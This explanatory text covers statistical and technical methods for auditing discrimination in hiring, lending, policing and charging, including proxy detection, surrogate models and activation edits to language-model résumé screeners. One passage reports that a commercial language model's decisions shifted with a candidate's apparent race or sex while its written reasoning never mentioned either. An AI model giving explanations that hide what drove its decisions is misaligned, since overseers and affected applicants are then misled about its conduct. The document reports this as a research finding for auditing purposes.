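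The problem is worse for software than for human decisions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, point out that if an algorithm does not use race, a regression that adjusts for all its inputs will find no effect of race. A vendor could present this as evidence of fairness, but the same result would hold for any algorithm that does not use race, however large the disparity it produced.

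### Risk-adjusted regression

Leaving out the irrelevant factors by hand is difficult, because almost every factor predicts performance at least slightly. Jung and colleagues propose to let each factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome the decision-maker is legitimately trying to achieve. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded factors to estimate each person's chance of the relevant outcome, such as doing the job well or repaying a loan.
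2. Compare decisions between groups among people with the same estimated chance.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the estimates are wrong by a given amount on average.

For the screener, the adjusted gap depends on how well the qualification tier predicts performance. If high-tier and low-tier applicants would do the job equally well, and nothing else on file predicts performance, everyone has the same estimated chance of performing well and the adjusted gap is the full 12 points. If the tier captures all differences in ability, the adjusted gaps are 6 and 2 points.

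An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police. Officers may frisk somebody they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
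|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

Adjusting for everything in the records shrank the disparity because they include reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some groups but which hardly predict whether a person has a weapon. Adjusting for risk enlarged it because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. Adding the precinct and type of location, in case police had a reason to frisk more in certain places, left the ratio for Black people at about 2 and lowered the ratio for Hispanic people only from 1.9 to 1.6.

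Jung and colleagues' framework measures whether differences in risk justify a disparity, which is close to the business necessity question in disparate impact law. They stress that it does not estimate the causal effect of race. The framework depends on a fair measure of the outcome. A weapon is either found or not, but supervisors' ratings of job performance can be biased. If an employer uses such ratings and supervisors mark down members of B, the estimated chances for B will be too low and part of the unjustified gap will seem justified.

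A single adjusted figure can also hide differences across levels of risk. Among people unlikely to have a weapon, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but the reverse was true among those more likely to have one. Whether an auditor finds a disparity between the two groups therefore depends on how the auditor weights the levels of risk.

### People and outcomes missing from the log

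Adjustment cannot repair a log if the people missing from it bias the comparison between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and half of each group are strong candidates. A chatbot questions applicants before they reach the screener. It lets through everyone from A and all the strong candidates from B, but only 100 of B's 500 weaker candidates. The screener then advances 60% of strong candidates and 20% of weaker ones, regardless of group.

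Of everyone who applied, 40% of A and 32% of B advanced. In the screener's log, however, the rates are 40% for A (400 of 1,000) and 53% for B (320 of 600), so an auditor who saw only the log might conclude that the process favours B. Adjusting for strength would remove the gap in the log, which would be a correct finding about the screener, but the auditor would still know nothing about the chatbot. This distortion is selection bias, and an auditor can detect it by asking for the counts at every earlier stage.

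Records also lack outcomes for people who were not selected. The New York police know whether a person was armed only if an officer frisked them, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Risk-adjusted regression relies on the assumption that people who were not selected would have turned out like selected people with the same records. But an officer may frisk someone because of a suspicious answer that the officer doesn't record on the form. The people frisked are then more likely to be armed than people with identical forms who were not frisked, and the model overestimates the risk of those who were not frisked.

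An employer can let some applicants through at random to see how people the algorithm would have rejected perform later, as Bana recommends in the interview with Smith. Doing so takes up some interviews and may lead to some poor hires, but an ordinary log doesn't otherwise show how those people would have performed.

### Outcome tests

Some auditors do not adjust for qualifications and look only at the people who were selected. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if a lender demands more of Black applicants, the Black borrowers it accepts should repay more often than its white borrowers. This approach, called an outcome test, needs no list of qualifications, so it seems to avoid omitted-variable bias.

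The outcome test can mislead because it compares averages, while a double standard is a difference in the threshold people have to meet. Suppose an employer hires everybody with at least a 50% chance of passing probation, regardless of group. It hires 1,000 people from group A, of whom 600 have a 90% chance of passing and 400 have a 60% chance. It also hires 1,000 people from group B, of whom 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 60% chance. On average, 78% of the hires from A pass, compared with 66% of those from B. An outcome test would suggest that the employer is harder on A, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

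The test can also miss real discrimination. If the employer starts turning away half of the B applicants who have a 60% chance, B's pass rate rises only to 70%, which is still below A's, so the test still points to bias against A.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because the averages include people far above the bar as well as those at the margin. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's bar and distribution of risk. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) note that the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of those distributions, which the data alone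 do not determine.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, in which an auditor infers a double standard against B only if B has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected. They prove that this inference is correct under one main condition: the share of B among applicants with the same predicted chance of success must either always rise or always fall as that chance increases.

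The condition can fail when it is easier to tell good applicants from bad ones in one group than in the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both suggest discrimination against it, even though the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops in California and found widespread discrimination in police searches of Black and Hispanic people.

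### Profits instead of defaults

Loans allow a better outcome test, because a lender can charge riskier borrowers more. If the lender prices every loan accurately and wants the same return from each, loans to different groups should be equally profitable even when the groups' default rates differ. Coots and colleagues used this idea to audit an online lending platform, calculating the annual return on 79,251 loans from 2019, with race and sex inferred mainly from names.

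Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid too little interest for their actual risk, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations. The lender demanded higher returns from riskier borrowers, as a cautious lender might, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable. Possible differences in how much groups shop around for good offers did not seem to matter either. The most likely cause was an error in predicting risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, but US lending law forbids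 lenders from doing that.

The test covers only loan prices. A lender could refuse a random half of its Black applicants and price the remaining loans fairly, and the returns would show no sign of bias. A group can therefore have a low approval rate while its approved members get favourable interest rates, so an auditor who measures only one of these should not describe the lender as fair or unfair overall.

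### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An auditor can rarely rule out an unrecorded factor, but can calculate how strong it would need to be to change the conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Take the screener's high tier, where it advances 48% of A and 42% of B. Suppose the employer objects that some applicants hold a professional licence, which the log does not record, and that more of them belong to A. If the licence raises anybody's chance of advancing by the same amount, it explains

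effect of the licence × (share of A who hold it − share of B who hold it).

If holding the licence raises an applicant's chance of advancing by 20 points, it explains the whole 6-point gap only if the share of applicants who hold it is 30 points higher in A than in B, since 0.30 × 20 = 6. For example, half of A and a fifth of B might hold it. In that case, 38% of the applicants without a licence would advance in each group.

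| Effect of the licence on the chance of advancing | How much more often A must hold it |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 points |
| 20 points | 30 points |
| 30 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 15 points |

The auditor can judge whether this is plausible by comparing the licence with factors whose strength is known. In the running example, living near the office adds 10 points and is 20 points more common in A, so it explains 2 points of the gap. The licence would have to matter three times as much as location to explain all 6 points alone. If location accounts for 2 of them, the licence has to explain only 4, for which a difference of 20 points is enough.

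The auditor should also allow for chance. The high tier has only 500 applicants from B, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 10.6 points. If the true gap is at the lower end, a licence held 7 points more often by one group would be enough to explain it. Chance and a modest hidden factor could together explain the observed gap, even though neither seems sufficient alone.

The calculation makes the objection specific enough for the auditor to check. Reading 200 high-tier résumés from each group would measure the difference in licence rates to within about 10 points, enough to tell 30 points from 10. If B holds the licence more often, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The auditor would also have to ask whether the job needs the licence. If it does not, the licence is like the diploma in *Griggs*, and would not justify the gap even if it explained it.

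The New York study handled hidden factors similarly. It assumed that an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and it set no limit on how much more common that factor could be in one group. Under this assumption, Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people at equal risk.

### When the decision-maker sees less

Sometimes a rule change alters what decision-makers can see, for reasons unrelated to the individual cases. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It can give causal evidence without a complete list of qualifications, because similar cases arrive before and after the change.

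California's "race-blind charging" is an example. Prosecutors in Yolo County began using software that hides race-related details in police reports. A prosecutor first decides from the edited report whether to bring charges, then sees the full file and must explain any change of mind. The district attorney said there was no evidence that prosecutors changed their decisions once they learned the person's race, according to Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021). This is weak evidence that race had not mattered before, since people who have committed to a decision and must justify changing it may well stick to it.

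The state later made the practice compulsory from January 2025, but some prosecutors' offices missed the deadline, several because of funding or computer problems (Law360, 2025). This uneven rollout would allow a stronger comparison. Suppose the gap in charging rates between Black and white arrestees was 6 percentage points in every office in 2024, then fell in 2025 to 3 points in the offices that complied and 5 points in the others. The gap shrank by 3 points with the software and 1 point without it, so the software accounts for 2 points of the reduction.

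This conclusion assumes that the gaps would otherwise have changed in parallel. An office that could not afford the software might also have lost staff, which could affect charging too. Random assignment would remove this doubt, and researchers have registered a trial, *Blind Justice*, mainly to test whether blind review narrows racial gaps in charging. They will also check whether prosecutors charge more people overall when they know less about them, perhaps because they feel less empathy.

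Even a perfect trial would measure only the effect of the hidden details on the prosecutor. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, the edited report still reflects that bias. The software may also leave clues to race, although Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* reports that it obscures race close to the theoretical limit.

Natural experiments can also help with missing outcomes. If an employer lowers its hiring standards for a month because of a rush of orders, it hires people it would normally reject and learns how they perform. *Measuring discrimination using natural experiments* (Rao and Reeves, 2025) uses changes like this to adjust for unrecorded differences between groups, given assumptions about how decision-makers choose.

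An auditor who can run the software often does not need a natural experiment. If a vendor's update removes names from résumés, the auditor can run last year's applications through both versions and compare the results. If the vendor refuses access, the auditor can compare the logs from before and after the update, but must then check that the mix of applicants did not change at the same time.

### Claims that need no causal assumption

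Some useful statements depend only on accurate records, while others need an assumption that the log cannot confirm:

| Claim | What it assumes beyond accurate records |
|---|---|
| The screener advanced 30% of A and 18% of B. | Nothing |
| In the high tier, it advanced 48% of A and 42% of B. | Nothing |
| Members of B are less likely to advance than equally promising members of A. | Estimates of success also hold for people who were never selected |
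| The screener holds B to a higher bar. | The groups' distributions of risk meet Gaebler and Goel's condition |
| Group membership costs high-tier members of B 6 points. | No unrecorded factor differs between the groups and affects the decision |

An auditor can also estimate how much of the disparity is due to the screener, compared with some other way of choosing among the same people. Suppose an alternative model, run on the same 10,000 logged applications, also advances 2,760 people, but takes 28% of A and 26% of B. Replacing the screener with this model would cut the gap from 12 points to 2. This causal claim requires no view about race as a cause, because nobody's race changes in the comparison, and both results can be observed.

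The Justice Department's 2026 opinion requires plaintiffs to show, among other things, that the screener causes the disparity. The rerun shows this, at least relative to the alternative model. To show that the alternative is equally effective, the auditor has to know how well the people the alternative selects would perform, including those the screener rejected. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same business need, because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models or whether it could have produced alternatives at similar cost.

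## Finding the inputs that stand in for the attribute

An employer can know that a screener causes a disparity without knowing what to change. An auditor with access to the model, or enough queries to it, can trace the disparity to particular inputs. The auditor has to show that an input predicts the protected attribute and that the model's output depends on the part of the input that predicts it.

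### A postcode that does no harm

Suppose a firm gets 1,000 applications from each of four postcodes. Group A makes up 90% of the applicants from North 1 and North 2, and group B makes up 90% of those from South 1 and South 2. Anyone who guesses an applicant's group from the postcode will be right 90% of the time.

One version of the firm's screener advances everybody from North 1 and South 1, two postcodes near a railway station. It advances 1,000 of the 2,000 members of A and 1,000 of the 2,000 members of B, so there is no disparity. Another version advances everybody from North 1 and North 2, which is 90% of A and 10% of B. In both versions, postcode decides the outcome and predicts group equally well. But the first version is harmless because it uses postcode only to select people who live near the station, which is unrelated to group.

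Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, turn this distinction into a test. They look for an intermediate calculation in the model that is both associated with the attribute and influential. If X is the result of the calculation and Z is the attribute, the association is

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when an applicant's X is replaced with that of another applicant chosen at random.

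In the example, "near the station" and "in the north" both have an influence of 50%. The association with group is 0 for "near the station" and 0.36 for "in the north". The association for the whole postcode is only 0.22, because you cannot tell from someone's group which of two similar postcodes they live in. Requiring prediction in both directions therefore helps to pick out the part of an input that corresponds to the attribute.

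Medical images can contain a strong proxy that does little harm by itself. Ceccon and colleagues found that a model could predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.998. Yet a model trained to detect disease from the same images did so almost equally well in women and men, with a gap of about 1 percentage point. The gap rose to 9 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the women with disease in the training data as healthy, and to 48 when they relabelled all of them. Predicting the attribute from the inputs therefore shows where bias could enter, but the auditor still has to check whether it did.

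### Proxy capacity

Average measures such as AUC can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes judging an input by its most revealing values. The auditor divides the input into ranges, calculates the group's share of the people in each range, and takes the highest share as the input's "proxy capacity". The input counts as a proxy if this share is at least

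T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of everybody in the data. B is the required strength of evidence, or how many times likelier members of the group must be than other people to have a value in that range. Using the same cut-off for every group would be much more lenient towards proxies for small groups. A cut-off of 95% requires a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

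In one simulation with 10,000 records, group members made up as much as 91% of the records in a small range of an input's values. But the AUC was 0.52 and the correlation 0.02, so an auditor relying on either average measure would have judged the input harmless. In the Adult census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men, and countries of origin such as China, India and Vietnam as proxies for Asian and Pacific Islander people.

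The choice of B can decide whether an input counts as a proxy. In a 2018 census survey of Californians, people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 12% of the data but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B set at 3, the threshold is 28%, so education counts as a proxy. With B at 19, which Sharma used in the simulations, the threshold would be 72%, and education would fall well below it. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, which is practical but makes existing practice the standard.

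The test checks only whether an input predicts the attribute, so it cannot distinguish the two postcode screeners. It also examines one input at a time. An auditor who inferred race with BISG cannot use the test on postcodes, because BISG already uses where people live to infer their race.

Sharma adds a correction to a flagged input instead of deleting it, and calculates the correction from the person's other inputs. A training procedure searches for corrections that lower the highest share without changing the input's values much. One version lowered the highest share for education in the California data from 29% to 16%, and kept about three quarters of what education contributed to the accuracy of income predictions.

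However, the model also receives the other inputs, so a flexible enough model could recalculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The inputs together still contain as much information about group as before. The experiments measured proxy capacity and accuracy, which do not show whether decisions became more equal. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

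### Removing and shuffling inputs

The auditor can test whether the output depends on an input by changing the input and rerunning the model. In the running example, giving everybody the same address removes the 2 points that come from living near the office, so the gap falls from 12 points to 10. The auditor should measure the change in the gap rather than rely on the usual importance scores, which measure the change in accuracy. An input can greatly affect accuracy without affecting the gap.

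Deleting an input and retraining the model is a different test, because it measures whether a new model without that input would have a smaller gap. The new model may put more weight on other proxies. Ceccon and colleagues deleted inputs from the Adult data one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with sex. Biased training labels did less damage as the remaining inputs became worse at predicting sex, so deleting only the most obvious proxy may achieve little.

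Another common method is to shuffle an input, giving each person the value of someone else chosen at random. If inputs are correlated, this can create impossible people. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The model was not trained on such people, so its outputs for them are weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* reported that shuffling still gave accurate results for linear models, but could be very misleading for random forests and neural networks.

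Only two of the ten inputs in that 2019 paper's simulation were correlated, so a single correlated pair can cause the problem.

Borgonovo and colleagues avoid impossible records by shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. This measures only the information unique to that input, so it can also mislead an auditor when inputs overlap. Suppose that postcode and commuting time are near duplicates, and each lowers B's average score by 5 points. Shuffling either one this way would hardly change the scores, although together they lower B's average by 10 points. The auditor should therefore test closely related inputs as a set.

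### Removing an attribute's indirect influence

If a system has no field for sex, the auditor cannot shuffle sex, but can remove information about it from the other inputs. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that adjusts each input until it has the same distribution in every group. With two groups, A and B, someone at the 30th percentile of B's test scores gets the score midway between the two groups' 30th-percentile scores. If A averages 70 and B averages 60, with the same spread, both groups average 65 after the adjustment. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the adjusted data and measures how much its accuracy falls.

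The researchers tried this on synthetic data in which three inputs were multiples of the same number, using a decision tree that relied on only one of them. A direct test correctly showed that the other two made no difference to the tree. With the indirect method, removing any one of the three lowered accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, because each carried the information the tree used.

For a protected attribute, the method measures the combined influence of everything related to group, including qualifications. In the running example, it would equalise qualification tiers as well as wording and addresses, which would remove most or all of the 12-point gap without showing which input was responsible. Adjusting one input at a time would help to separate their effects.

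The method can also leave information about group membership in the inputs, because it treats each input separately. Suppose half of each group is in the high tier. In group A, only the high-tier applicants live near the office, while in group B only the low-tier applicants do. Tier and address each have the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes nothing, yet together they reveal each applicant's group.

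Accuracy is a poor measure of an input's influence if the model is already inaccurate. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, Adler and colleagues got noisy rankings of the inputs when they used accuracy, and clearer ones when they measured how often the model's outputs changed. The second measure also suits an audit better, since the aim is to find what affects the decisions, whether or not they are correct.

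### Searching the model's code

An auditor who has the code can look for the calculation that stands in for the attribute. A program by Datta and colleagues checks every expression in a model, such as each question in a decision tree, and lists those whose association with the protected attribute and influence on the model's output both exceed chosen limits. A person then decides which are acceptable, since business necessity may justify some. To repair the others, the program replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

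A decision tree trained on the Adult data without the sex attribute first split on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that split but replaced a later split on education with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status on the result.

Searching the code can reveal a proxy that does not show up in overall approval rates. In one example, a bank that favours white applicants also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. These extra offers even out approval rates across races, but the code still contains a test that sorts postcodes by race.

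However, the search depends on how the developer wrote the program, so a developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The search can also miss a proxy that consists of many different expressions, each with a weak influence. It handles linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, so it is not a tool for auditing language models.

### Imitating the system with a simpler model

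An auditor without the system's code can train a simple model to reproduce its scores and then inspect that surrogate. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses a type of model that mostly adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so an auditor can plot each input's contribution. One model is trained on the system's scores and another on actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers defaulted. Differences between the two suggest where the system departs from the evidence. The method needs only past scores and outcomes, with no new queries to the system.

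The surrogate worked well on systems whose inputs were known. For a simple formula that scores police stops for the risk of a weapon, the surrogate recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs no weight. The Chicago police had published 16 variables and said their risk score used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

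The results for COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, are harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues did not know which inputs it used. The surrogate gave Black defendants higher risk, and white defendants lower risk, than the recorded outcomes supported. But they also found that the surrogate and the outcome model tended to make large errors about the same people, as would happen if both lacked a useful input. The data therefore probably omitted something that COMPAS used.

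A missing input can make group membership look like a cause. If the auditor's data include group but not the professional licence from the earlier example, the surrogate will add points for belonging to A, even though the screener has no field for group. A surrogate may also put weight on postcode when the system uses commuting time, because the two are correlated.

A surrogate can also match nearly all of a system's decisions and still miss most of the gap between groups. Suppose a hidden rule causes the screener in the running example to reject 150 members of B whom it would otherwise advance. A surrogate that missed only this rule would agree with 98.5% of the screener's 10,000 decisions. But it would advance 25.5% of B instead of 18%, and so miss 7.5 points of the 12-point gap. The auditor should check that the surrogate reproduces each group's advancement rate and, if queries are possible,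 confirm any suspected proxy by varying that input in queries to the real system.

### Explaining one person's decision

These methods describe a model's behaviour across many people, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision regardless of the person's other characteristics. They call the decision biased if every such set either includes the protected attribute or fits only people from one group.

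In one example, a small neural network classified a man named Yahya as a good credit risk. His age, savings, loan duration, marital status and reason for borrowing were enough to guarantee that result. Sex is not on the list, but the explanation fits only men, because Yahya was single and wanted a car, and the data contained no single women borrowing for a car.

Sonna and Grastien then ask whether a comparable woman would get the same result. They keep age, savings and loan duration the same and change marital status to "not single". The network also classifies this woman as a good risk, so they judge Yahya's treatment fair even though the explanation contains a proxy for sex.

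The verdict depends on which people the auditor decides are comparable. It also depends on the data, since one single woman borrowing for a car would break the link between the explanation and sex. The researchers reduced every input to two values and offered the example as a proof of concept, so it does not show that the method would work on a large commercial system.

### Editing a language model's internal representation

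A screener built on a language model reads text, so an auditor has no columns to shuffle. A name, a college or a turn of phrase can signal the applicant's group. The model converts the text into lists of numbers, called activations. An auditor with access to these can look for the attribute in them.

Karvonen and Marks first tried four written instructions telling models not to discriminate, and turned to activations when these failed. With short prompts, the racial gaps in four open-weight models stayed below 2 points. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

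An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have found no sign of bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

To alter the attribute inside the model, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction, u. They then moved every activation, v, to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

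v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 4 and the other −2, every activation's position moves to 1. The edit applies at every layer and to every piece of text, for race and sex at once.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the researchers removed names and signalled race only through an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. They had calculated the direction from a separate set of invented texts, so this is good evidence that the models were responding to something the colleges share with other signals of race, though that could still include social class or other associations.

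Karvonen and Marks could not try the edit on the commercial models, three of which had shown racial gaps of 6 to 9 points, because it requires access to a model's internals. They report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) had earlier cut racial bias by about half in two smaller models, but with an edit that worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

An edit is useful for tracing bias only if it changes the intended concept and little else. After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The knowledge test and acceptance rates are broad checks and could miss a narrower side effect, such as a model giving less credit for volunteer work in a Black community organisation.

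Later studies of similar edits have mixed results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that edits against dialect bias improved every measure of bias in all six models tested and largely preserved fluency in standard English. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) examined 47 texts from an edited Gemma 3 model that was supposed to rewrite stereotypes. It attributed 11 failures to entanglement, in which the edit affects more than the intended concept, and five to leftover bias. For example, "Boys are careless" became a claim that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility.

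Neither study tested hiring decisions, so an auditor of a screener needs further checks. One is to see whether the edited model still scores résumés differently when they differ only in relevant experience. Another is to move the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If that shrinks the gap just as much, the original edit probably disrupted the model's decisions in general, and the reduction is not evidence that race caused the gap.
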